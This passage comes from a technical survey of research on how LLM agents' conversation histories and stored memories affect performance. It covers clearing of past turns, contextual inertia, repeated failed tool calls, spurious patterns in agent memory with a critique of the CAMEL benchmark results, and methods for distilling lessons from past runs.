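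Clearing also removes information that the agent needs. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with the full history, 54.5 with periodic clearing and 52.5 with the window. The model also did best with the full history on WebShop. An ALFWorld agent must remember which places it has searched, since the game doesn't list them. Wan and colleagues examined 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen and found some that required this kind of memory. Clearing did better than the window on those tasks because it sometimes keeps up to 11 turns. In another task, the agent with the longer history decided that the task was unsolvable and kept typing "exit" until its history was next cleared.

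### Earlier answers in conversations

Conversations allow a cleaner test because researchers can remove the model's own words and change nothing else. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. They replaced all of the model's earlier responses with "Acknowledged", kept the user messages, and had the model write a new final answer. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller controlled set, the score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the original length, so shortening the responses did not cause the gain.

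They also replaced one response at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one that helped. This share is probably too high, since each replay also gives the model another chance to succeed. However, edited replays did better than unedited ones in a control with Qwen3-14B, so the harm seems to come from particular turns. The same test is harder with agents, because a reply such as "Nothing happens" means little without the command that caused it.

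*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model being misled by its own earlier response. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and later asked for a similar method, t-SNE, instead. The model kept the Jaccard distance setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without its earlier response in the prompt, the model wrote correct code.

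Chen, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) reported in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* that models hold to their earlier reasoning whether or not it is sound, which they call contextual inertia. They used conversations in which the user adds or corrects information, and had GPT-4o rate how closely the reasoning in the final answer followed the previous response. The ratings were mostly high, and about equally so whether the final answer was right or wrong. This comparison tests their claim only indirectly, because a conversation can end with a right answer despite unsound earlier reasoning.

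GPT-4o also traced 70% to 90% of the wrong answers to earlier responses and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. These figures cover only problems that the model usually solved when it received all the information at once. Including harder problems would probably lower the share traced to earlier responses.

Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward final answers that the same model would find likely if it had all the information in a single message. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems revealed bit by bit from 49.3% to 71.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 63.6%. The trained model still followed its earlier reasoning closely in conversations where the original model had succeeded, but less closely where the original model had failed. This selectivity is an advantage over the consistency training described earlier, which reduced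 the influence of helpful and harmful cues alike.

### Keeping or clearing failed actions

Ji advises developers to leave failed actions in the context, arguing that a model that sees a failed action and the resulting error becomes less likely to try something similar. The inertia results favour deleting failed actions, because each one is another example for the agent to imitate. Experiments support both predictions about whether a recorded failure makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the action.

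In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Before a tool call failed, the models gave it a probability of 0.06 among four candidate actions. With the failed call and its error message in the history, the probability rose to 0.54. About 83% of the effect came from the call's presence in the history, regardless of the reply.

Yet deleting the failure made repetition worse. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 tasks with each of several ways of recording failures:

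| Treatment of failed calls | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 31 | 42 |
| Kept, with an instruction not to repeat them | 24 | 58 |
| Deleted | 80 | 33 |
| Replaced by a description that doesn't quote the call | 16 | 33 |
| Kept, but the program blocks the same text | 8 | 42 |

Deleting the failed call restored the prompt that had produced it, and because the model always wrote its most probable output, it made the same call again. Random sampling would reduce this problem. Less repetition did not lead to more completed tasks, because a model this small makes many other errors.

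Gumaan found a weaker effect in the larger models of each family. With Qwen3-8B, a record clearly discouraged repetition. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sampled the next action in 300 histories from CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, with and without the record of the latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Most of these calls need not have been failures, so model size isn't the only difference between the two studies.

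Even with the full history, agents repeated an earlier call and got the same result at least once in 29.0% of runs. Summarising older turns raised this to 57.3%, and adding an explicit list of past actions to the summaries helped little.

Shortening the history also lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate on CodeGym, from 31.7% to 25.1% with summaries and 18.0% with simple truncation. The same model did better with less history in Wan and colleagues' environments. A likely reason is that several of those environments show the agent what it needs at every step. Rush Hour and 2048 display the board, and Hangman lists the letters already guessed, whereas a CodeGym agent has to remember what its earlier calls returned.

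Two further results fit the earlier point that an agent can safely forget a failed action only if it changed nothing. In ALFWorld, where the failed commands had no effect, Wang and colleagues found that deleting the two latest failed commands raised success by 13.6 to 20.0 points. (They measured this on different runs from the smaller gain for deleting one.)

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues paused AppWorld runs just after an agent had changed some data, then replaced the confirmation with a false message that nothing had changed. The success rate fell from 49% to 38%. In tasks where the agent had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs with the false message, compared with 4% with the true one. An agent that has lost the record of a payment might similarly pay twice.

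Sometimes an agent should repeat a failed call, such as when a server is briefly unavailable. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that five of six open models retried in at most 37% of such cases when they saw only the error. Removing the failed call and adding advice about what to do next made Llama models stop when they should have continued. Keeping the call and putting the same advice in a new user message avoided this, although it wasn't the best option for every model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this method raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark.

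Ji's advice is therefore most likely to be right when the failed action changed something, the error message contains information needed for the next attempt, or the agent would otherwise repeat the action. Clearing is more likely to be right when the failed actions had no effect, the current observation shows the state of the task, and the agent is already stuck in a loop.

A short summary can sometimes replace the full record of an agent's earlier turns, depending on what it includes. Wan and colleagues examined 15 failed runs on difficult web research questions and found that 7 of the summaries left out approaches that had already failed. When the agent had only summaries after each cut to the record, it answered early in 63.7% of runs, and 37.4% of those early answers were right. When it also kept the latest six turns, it answered early in 30.8% of runs, and 63.3% of those early answers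 were right.

Clearing the history after each of the 20 resumes would probably do little harm, because the reviews don't depend on each other. The agent would still need the hiring criteria, its notes on earlier candidates and a reminder of any tool that had failed.

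## A benchmark of spurious correlations in agent memory

An agent's history normally disappears when its task ends, but an agent with a memory can store parts of it, including any accidental patterns, and retrieve them for later tasks. *The Trap of Trajectory* (May 2026) presents a benchmark of such patterns and a correction called CAMEL. Its main finding is that memory made agents more accurate when the stored records were clean, but made them rely more on spurious patterns when the records contained them. The classification of patterns is useful, but the results for CAMEL are much harder to trust because most of them improve by exactly the same amount.

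### Three ways a false pattern arises

In the first pattern, a recorded common cause produces both the cue and the correct action. In the paper's example, this cause is the task type. A heating task brings up memories that mention a microwave and also makes "go to microwave" the correct action. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, which fails if such a memory comes up during a cooling task. It could avoid this mistake by checking the recorded task type.

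In the second pattern, the record doesn't show the common cause. For example, sellers with large marketing budgets tend to describe their products as "premium", and their products also tend to meet common requirements. The shop's catalogue doesn't list marketing budgets, so an agent may take the word "premium" as a sign that a product fits the request.

The third pattern comes from selection on a shared effect, the collider structure that DICE applies to demonstrations. Products rank higher in a search if they match the request or are cheap. An agent that remembers only the top three results may see a link between low price and a good match that doesn't exist in the full catalogue. The benchmark question is whether a cheap, top-ranked item has the required capacity, and "yes" counts as the spurious answer.

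However, this kind of selection usually creates the opposite link. Suppose 30% of products match the request, 25% are cheap, the two properties are unrelated, and either is enough to put a product in the top results. Then 63% of the top results match, but only 30% of the cheap ones do, because cheap products reach the top results whether or not they match. An agent misled by the selection should therefore say "no". A positive link can arise if the two causes reinforce each other, but an agent that says "yes" may just be assuming that good features go together.

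### Finding the patterns

The benchmark draws on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and LoCoMo. LoCoMo is a set of ten long conversations with questions about what the speakers said. The table shows how many cue-outcome pairs the benchmark contains.

| Source | Material analysed | Recorded cause | Unrecorded cause | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,200 expert trajectories | 1,198 | 1,024 | 1,137 |
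| ScienceWorld | 191 expert trajectories | 2,041 | 2,315 | 1,904 |
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations | 621 | 538 | 649 |
| WebShop | 81 trajectories | 3,512 | 3,187 | 3,846 |

To find these pairs, the researchers turn each trajectory into variables, such as the task type, the room and the action at each step. They then build a causal graph with the PC algorithm, a standard statistical method. It starts with a link between every two variables, removes the link if the two are independent after accounting for other variables, and then determines the direction of as many remaining links as it can.

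The researchers derive part of the graph from time order and metadata. A later event can't cause an earlier one, and under ALFWorld's rules cooling an object changes its temperature, so they fix that arrow in advance. This is sound for a simulated game but less reliable for conversations, where the arrows are based on words such as "because", since people are often wrong about causes.

Each candidate pair must pass two tests. In the first, the correlation between cue and outcome must disappear once the common cause is held constant. For example, going to the fridge first correlates with success in ALFWorld at 0.62, but at only 0.03 after the researchers account for task type. In the second, they replay or rewrite trajectories with the common cause fixed and check that the correlation disappears there too.

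With little data, a correlation can seem to disappear when it has only shrunk. In a sample of 81 trajectories, a correlation below about 0.22 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the first test could treat a real remaining correlation as zero.

Unrecorded causes are even harder to verify, because nobody can hold a marketing budget constant if the data don't include it. The researchers use a measured variable as a stand-in for the missing one. Their household example is also doubtful. In it, agents with better policies both explore in a spiral and succeed more often, so spirals seem to cause success. But the trajectories come from an expert, whose quality should vary little, and an ALFWorld agent goes to furniture by name without choosing a path.

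### What the ratio counts

The researchers write the correlated records into the agent's memory, leave the current task unchanged, and ask a question designed to make the agent rely on the false pattern. About 40% of the questions come in the middle of a run and 60% at the end. The spurious reasoning ratio is the percentage of cases in which the agent reasons from the false pattern. Because the questions are designed to trigger this error, a ratio of 40% doesn't mean that the agent makes it in 40% of ordinary decisions.

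Many of the questions also ask for a prediction instead of an action. One tells the agent that it visited the fridge first and asks whether the task will succeed, with "yes" as the spurious answer. But a cue can be good evidence for an outcome without causing it, as a falling barometer is for rain. If most cooling tasks succeed, "yes" may be correct, and only the agent's reasoning could show whether it relied on the fridge visit or on the task type. An answer given at the end of a run also can't have affected the actions in that run.

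### Accuracy and reliance on planted patterns

The table shows ALFWorld results for Llama 4, the study's main model, with four memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 retrieve entries whose vectors are similar to the current query's. G-Memory and AriGraph store entries in a network and also follow the links between them.

| Memory system | Accuracy with clean memory (%) | Ratio, recorded cause (%) | Ratio, unrecorded cause (%) | Ratio, selection (%) |
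|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 58.4 | 31.7 | 48.3 | 24.9 |
| Mem0 | 59.8 | 36.4 | 53.9 | 29.7 |
| G-Memory | 83.4 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 34.2 |
| AriGraph | 71.6 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 38.7 |

G-Memory's accuracy was 25 points higher than A-Mem's, but agents using G-Memory followed each kind of pattern about 10 points more often. On ALFWorld, unrecorded causes misled the agents most, as expected if agents can correct only for what they can see. On LoCoMo, however, recorded causes misled them most, with ratios between 58.9% and 72.4%. The irregularities in the CAMEL results, described below, are a reason to treat all these figures with caution.

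Giving agents memory raised both their accuracy on clean records and their reliance on spurious patterns. The increase in reliance is partly due to the comparison itself, because an agent without memory has no planted record to follow and can reach the spurious answer only by guessing or from general knowledge. A fairer control would give the agent the same records with the false pattern broken, or unrelated records of the same length.

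In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web agents a short piece of advice in matched helpful and misleading versions. They also included a control of the second kind, in which the advice was for a different task on the same website. The table shows the change in success rate on 231 specially built tasks when the advice was visible at every step.

| Model | No memory (%) | Helpful advice | Misleading advice | Advice for another task |
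|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1 | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

Advice for another task changed success by less than three points, so most of the harm came from the misleading content rather than the extra text. Chen and colleagues stress that stronger models lost more points, but those models did not lose a larger share of their successes. Misleading advice removed between 79% and 94% of each model's successes. The advice was also a stronger cue than an accidental correlation, because it was an explicit instruction to do the wrong thing, whereas a record that happens to mention a microwave contains no instruction.

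### The steps after a misleading retrieval

*The Trap of Trajectory* also measures an agent's accuracy on the decisions that follow a single spurious retrieval. Accuracy dropped and then partly recovered, so the retrieval harmed more than the decision it was made for. The pattern resembles the model of long tasks in which an agent can leave the right track and return to it.

To examine what happens after the first wrong step, Chen and colleagues ran each task from the same state with and without the advice. They always used the model's most probable output, so the first difference between the two runs must come from the advice. In tests on WebArena, the agent's first action followed the misleading advice in 63% to 72% of runs. This is a strong case of what Xiong, Lin and colleagues call experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*.

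Runs diverted by misleading advice seldom returned to the course of the run without memory. For the two Qwen models, 7% to 15% had done so by step 14, compared with 27% to 42% of runs diverted by helpful advice. This is an imperfect measure of recovery, because the run without memory may itself have failed, and an agent can recover by a different route.

The harm also depended on how long the model could see the advice. Qwen3.5-27B did significantly worse when it saw the misleading advice at every step than when it saw it only at the first. Across three benchmarks, misleading advice had no consistent effect where tasks took a median of 3 steps, but it lowered the three open models' scores by 4.5 to 20.8 points where the median was 7 steps and by 9.5 to 21.2 points where it was 15. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task length.

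### How CAMEL edits the memory

CAMEL tries to remove the influence of the situation in which the agent wrote a record. It works on the vectors that the memory system uses for retrieval and leaves the text unchanged. It treats the vector h of each entry as a sum:

h = content + context + noise.

Entries written in the same step, such as while the agent is at a countertop, have the same context. CAMEL therefore keeps a running average of the vectors written so far in that step and subtracts it from the next one. For the n-th entry, the stored vector is

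h_n − (h_1 + … + h_{n−1}) / (n − 1).

Suppose three numbers measure how much an entry is about a tomato, a plate and the countertop, in that order. The agent writes an entry about the tomato, with the vector (1, 0, 2), and then one about the plate, with the vector (0, 1, 2). The second is stored as (0, 1, 2) − (1, 0, 2) = (−1, 1, 0). The subtraction removes the countertop value, as intended, but it also gives the plate entry a negative value for the tomato.

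The first entry has nothing before it, so CAMEL stores it unchanged. If the agent writes only one entry before it moves on, the subtraction does nothing. The researchers exploit this in a test of deliberate attacks by inserting one rephrased version of a false pattern at each of many steps.

CAMEL's second rule is to choose what to store without considering whether a run succeeded, because a memory that keeps only successful runs selects on the outcome. With vector-based memories, it stores every entry that isn't an exact duplicate of an existing one. This prevents selection by outcome at the storage stage, but the memory also keeps failed runs.

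At retrieval, CAMEL looks for directions in which the vectors vary more between steps than within them, and assumes that these reflect context. For each entry that the memory system has retrieved, it computes

σ = median of |v_1 · h|, …, |v_L · h|,

where h is now the stored vector and v_1 to v_L are the context directions. Entries with a low σ go first. CAMEL drops none of the retrieved entries, so a misleading record still reaches the agent and only its position changes.

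CAMEL also risks removing useful information about the task type. An agent's task type stays the same within a step and changes between tasks, so CAMEL would tend to treat it as context to be ignored. The task type can create a false link between a microwave and an action, but it is also one of the best indicators of which memory the agent needs. In the household experiments of Verma and colleagues, agents failed almost every task when both demonstrations had the wrong task type.

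### Improvements that are too regular

According to the paper, CAMEL made agents more accurate on clean records and less reliant on all three patterns, with every memory system and dataset. The table shows three of the results, which differ in model, memory system and dataset. Each cell gives the percentage before and after adding CAMEL.

| Setting | Accuracy | Recorded cause | Unrecorded cause | Selection |
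|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, A-Mem, WebShop | 51.8 → 59.4 | 34.6 → 15.6 | 67.2 → 47.9 | 28.1 → 9.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, G-Memory, ScienceWorld | 64.5 → 72.1 | 57.6 → 38.6 | 81.9 → 62.6 | 43.4 → 25.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AriGraph, LoCoMo | 74.1 → 81.7 | 61.3 → 42.3 | 88.2 → 68.9 | 51.4 → 33.0 |
| Change in all three | +7.6 | −19.0 | −19.3 | −18.4 |

For Mistral and Qwen, the same four changes recur, to a tenth of a point, in all 32 combinations of model, memory system and dataset. For Llama 4, these four values account for 54 of 64 changes, and the other ten each differ from the usual value by a whole number of points.

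Separate experiments would not produce this, because random variation between runs would make the measured changes differ even if CAMEL had exactly the same effect everywhere. The paper reports standard deviations of up to about 10 points across six runs. For what appears to be the same result, the 82.2% accuracy of A-Mem with CAMEL on ScienceWorld, it gives a standard deviation of 10.3 points in one table and 1.0 in another.

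The discussion of the Mistral and Qwen results calls the trends consistent with those for Llama 4 and doesn't mention the identical changes. Whatever their origin, these figures can't all be independent measurements, so they aren't usable evidence of how well CAMEL works. Finding that out would require rerunning the experiments.

The same problem weakens the ablations, which removed parts of CAMEL, because they reuse the full method's figures. Agents relied more on recorded causes without the subtraction and more on unrecorded causes without the reordering. With A-Mem on ALFWorld, for example, subtracting only half of the average raised the ratio for recorded causes from 12.7% to 17.1%. A simpler way of finding the context directions raised the ratio for unrecorded causes from 29.0% to 41.2%. No ablation removed only the storage rule, so its effect on selection is untested.

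### Keeping or removing the cue

Varying the cue and the situation separately is a more direct test for a false pattern. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model six film reviews as its memory, with the tag "[!]" on every positive one. They tested the model on negative reviews with the tag and positive reviews without it. The right answer depends only on the review, so a model that follows the tag gets both wrong. This resembles the planted triggers in text classification, but adds a test in which the cue is missing.

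The benchmark applies the same idea to maths problems. In one case, all the remembered problems contained the word "younger" and required addition, and the model also added when a new problem with that word required subtraction. This kind of error became more frequent with more remembered problems. In contrast, more demonstrations generally reduced the effect of Tang and colleagues' triggers, so adding examples doesn't reliably help or hurt.

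Tran and colleagues also tried to detect from the model's activations, before it answered, whether it was being misled. Given one misled case and one correct case, their method picked out the misled one 92% of the time when the tag was on the wrong kind of review and 97% of the time when the tag was missing. On the maths problems, both figures were about 79%. The method requires a set of prepared test questions and access to the activations, so it can't be used on models available only through a paid service.

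These tests involve single answers, but the same design would work for the microwave example. In a cooling task, the agent would get memories that mention a microwave, and in a heating task, it would get memories with that mention removed. If it goes to the microwave in the first case, or fails to in the second, it is following the mention and not the task. Its actions would show this without the need to ask whether the task will succeed.

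## Past runs and the lessons drawn from them

Researchers planted the false patterns in those memory benchmarks, but an agent that saves its runs can also fill its memory with its own errors. Each saved run may later serve as a demonstration, and the agent often can't tell whether the run was correct. Xiong and colleagues followed three GPT-4o-mini agents over long sequences of tasks to see what happens as such a memory grows.

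- **EHRAgent** writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It did 2,392 tasks and read four past runs before each one.
- **AgentDriver** predicts the path that a car should take over the next three seconds. It did 2,000 tasks and read one past run before each.
- **CIC-IoT Agent** sorts network traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. It did 1,200 tasks and read three past runs before each.

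Every agent began with 100 or 180 records and followed one of four rules about what to add. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that passed an automatic check by an LLM | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

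Storing every run gave EHRAgent about 24 times as many records but lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points. Storing only verified runs more than doubled its accuracy. The differences for CIC-IoT Agent are small enough to be due to chance.

A deployed agent doesn't have known answers, so the automatic check is the more realistic filter. For EHRAgent, the check was only the model's own signal that it had finished the task, but filtering by it still helped a lot. For AgentDriver, an LLM judged each predicted path, and the agent did worse with the runs the LLM approved than with no new runs.

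### Copying and error propagation

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to "experience following", which means that the more a task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the agents copied. Similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would produce the same correlation. A second experiment is more convincing because it changes the record and keeps the task the same, as in the comparison of D with D′. AgentDriver retrieved the same past tasks as before, but the researchers replaced the path it had predicted in each one with the true path. From the start, the agent did better with the corrected records. The gap widened over time when it stored all runs or all those the LLM approved. When it stored only verified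 runs, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

The gap widens because an agent that copies an error then stores a new run containing that error. A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose that each task uses one past run, that the agent fails 20% of the time when that run is correct and 60% of the time when it is wrong, and that it stores everything. If x is the long-run share of wrong records, then

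x = 0.2 · (1 − x) + 0.6 · x,

which gives x = 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. An agent that stored only correct runs would fail 20% of the time. If a wrong record caused failure 90% of the time, the share would rise to 67%. (The numbers are invented.) So errors spread, but the memory doesn't have to become entirely wrong.

Some correct records also made poor demonstrations. They resembled the new task, but the agent's output had little in common with theirs. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. To remove such records, they deleted any that the agent had retrieved about five times or more with poor results on average. When the program scored those results against known answers, EHRAgent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% and CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When it used the LLM's judgment instead, CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. An inaccurate judge admits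 wrong records and also deletes good ones.

### From runs to lessons

Many systems store lessons instead of runs to leave out task-specific details. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested four memory formats on a coding agent based on GPT-5-mini. Before each task, the agent received three items from memory, all from benchmarks other than the current one. Without memory, it solved 52.3% of tasks within three attempts, averaged over six benchmarks. It solved 53.4% with the commands and outputs of whole runs, 53.8% with extracted workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with general insights. The differences are small for benchmarks of at most 100 tasks each, but the order is what one would expect if task-specific details hurt performance.

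Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found larger differences. They gave an agent five past runs either as cleaned-up traces or as a skill, a short file of instructions, checks and pitfalls that a model writes from the same runs. The table shows success rates in percent. Codex and Gemini CLI are coding agents from OpenAI and Google, and the benchmarks consist mostly of command-line work.

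| Agent and benchmark | No memory | Traces, five successes | Skill, five successes | Traces, five failures | Skill, five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 44.5 | 75.5 | 28.4 | 51.6 |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 62.3 | 79.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
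| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 55.2 | 74.3 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2 | 53.1 | 66.9 | 47.7 | 46.2 |

A skill distilled from five successful runs beat the traces of those runs in all six settings. Traces keep the dead ends along with the useful steps. On Terminal-Bench 2, Codex scored 15 points lower with traces than with no memory, even though every source run had succeeded. But a skill written only from failed runs did worse than no memory in every setting. Distilling a run removes clutter but also adds an interpretation, which can be wrong.

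### What a success label leaves open

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how such interpretations go wrong in several systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank. ExpeL keeps one list of rules. A language model reads the agent's runs, including failed and successful attempts at the same task, and adds, edits or removes rules. ReasoningBank has a model judge whether each run succeeded and then write strategies from both successes and failures. Before a new task, it retrieves the strategies from the most similar past tasks.

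In both systems, the model that writes the lesson receives the outcome of the run but not the reason for it. The spraybottle demonstration has six actions, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible sets of actions that might have been necessary. Identifying the right set takes 6 bits, and a success or failure label provides at most 1. General knowledge and the observations in the run narrow the choice, but the lesson is still a guess.

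Lee and colleagues describe a case in which ExpeL drew the wrong lesson. In a successful ALFWorld run, the agent had to look at a pencil under a lamp. It turned on the lamp at turn 4 while the pencil lay on the desk beside it, but the game ended only at turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil. The correct lesson is that the agent must hold the object. After reviewing this run with several others, ExpeL edited its rule to state that the task is complete when the object is at the lamp, "either on the surface or in your hand".

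Later the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp, a task it solved when run without memory. With memory, it followed the rule, lit the lamp with the vase still on the desk and declared the task done. Lee and colleagues had added a command that lets the agent end a run early, so its false belief that it had finished ended the run in failure. In the original game, the run would have continued and the agent might have noticed that something was missing.

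### Tracing failures to memory

Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures by an agent with memory on tasks that it had solved in all three of its runs without memory. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with one of five memory systems, and the tasks came from five benchmarks. An LLM judge compared each failed run with a successful one to find the cause. In 184 cases (52%), it found that the agent had followed an item in memory.

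| Memory system | Average score | Failures | Item was wrong | Item was for other tasks | Agent misused item | Agent missed a better item | No link to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 101 | 31 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 52 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 41 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 68 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 36 |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 62 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
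| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 46 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

The average score without memory was 79.5. WikiTrace is the researchers' own system. "Lessons alone" uses WikiTrace's lessons without the links to the runs they came from.

Agent Workflow Memory stores routines from successful runs, and these were almost never false. They misled the agent mostly when they belonged to other tasks or when the agent misread them. Rules about why something worked were false far more often. This fits the point about labels, since such rules add a claim about the cause to the record of what the agent did.

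The judge's verdicts are uncertain. It counted a link if the agent's reasoning mentioned an item or if its actions followed the item's steps, but the agent might have failed even without the item. The judge may also have missed some links, because models often don't mention the cues that influence them.

### Gain and Regression

A count of failures also needs a baseline, because an agent sometimes fails a task that it usually solves. Lee and colleagues therefore measured two rates. Let B be the majority outcome of three runs without memory and M the outcome of a run with memory, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

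Gain = P(M = 1 | B = 0) and Regression = P(M = 0 | B = 1).

Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves, and regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task. The probability that it solves the task in at least two of three runs is 0.9³ + 3 · 0.9² · 0.1 = 97%, so the task will almost certainly count as solved. The agent will still fail the next run 10% of the time, with or without memory.

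To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues ran the agent three more times without memory. It failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved. Regression was 6.5% with lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. Although many failures traced back to a lesson, the lessons prevented more failures on these tasks than they caused. With the older systems, Regression was similar to a rerun's or higher. Memory helped much more on tasks the agent had failed before. Compared with a rerun, Gain was 35 points higher with WikiTrace, 27 with lessons alone and 7 to 14 with the older systems.

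Negative transfer therefore does occur in single cases like the vase, but it is easy to overstate. If we count the tasks that an agent solved without memory and failed with it, but don't rerun the agent, we will mistake ordinary variation between runs for harm caused by memory.

### Linking lessons to their source

WikiTrace lets the agent check a lesson by linking it to a summary of why its source run succeeded or failed and to the full record of that run. The agent reads all the lessons at the start. It is prompted to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

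In a Minecraft crafting task, for example, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. When it had the same lessons without links to the runs, it followed the wrong lesson and failed.

Lee and colleagues attribute the lower Regression to this access, but the version with lessons alone also lacked the instruction to check them. On three text-based benchmarks, WikiTrace outperformed lessons alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points even in runs where the agent never opened a source. In those runs, the agent also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Part of the benefit may therefore come from telling the agent to be sceptical. Testing a version with the instruction but without useful source files would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of access.

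Opening a source helped most when the agent had already run into a problem. When a blocked action led it to look for a specific fact, such as the form of a command, WikiTrace scored 17.3 points higher than lessons alone. The advantage was 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong.

Lee and colleagues got different results from failed runs than Jiang and colleagues did. On two benchmarks, lessons from failed runs alone gave better scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and combining both worked best. One possible reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues drew separate lessons from failures on many tasks, and such runs still contain many valid steps. Jiang and colleagues merged five failures into one file of instructions, which may have contained no working procedure. Failed runs were also riskier in the study by Lee and colleagues. With lessons alone, Regression was highest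 when every lesson came from a failure, at 9.3% and 9.4%.

### Wrong rules that return

WikiTrace builds its memory once, from runs done without memory. An agent that keeps learning faces a further problem because its existing rules shape the runs it learns new rules from. This can lead to what Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call "error reproduction".

The lamp rule shows how a mistaken rule could persist after it is deleted. Suppose the agent follows the rule, lights the lamp and leaves the vase on the desk. It then happens to pick up the vase while tidying up, and the task succeeds. A model that reads this run finds a lit lamp, a vase on the desk and a success, so it may write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule leaves the stored run and the new rule in place.

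Anti-Persistence, the researchers' alternative, stores runs and outcomes but no rules. Before each task, the agent can read similar runs as they are, or have a model turn them into action patterns, a general plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. It discards this guidance when the task ends. To choose among the four options, the program looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and scores each option as

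average reward + 0.5 · √(ln N / n).

N is the number of past tasks the agent looked up, and n is how many of them used that option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the option needed an extra model call. The second term favours options the agent has rarely tried. With ten past tasks, it adds 0.54 to an option tried twice and 0.38 to one tried four times.

Wang and colleagues tested the design with three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The average success rate over the nine combinations of model and benchmark was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored runs, 49.0% with stored rules and 49.3% with both runs and rules. In line with the title *More Memory, Worse Agents*, adding rules to stored runs usually made agents worse, but stored rules alone beat a ReAct agent without memory in all nine combinations.

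Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use each run, which could explain why it outperforms stored runs. A narrower comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | No memory (%) | Guidance kept (%) | Guidance discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
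| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding the guidance helped every time, and Llama benefited greatly from memory when the guidance was discarded but hardly at all when it was kept. But these results don't show that errors reproduced themselves, because guidance written for one task can also mislead the agent directly when it appears in the prompt for another.

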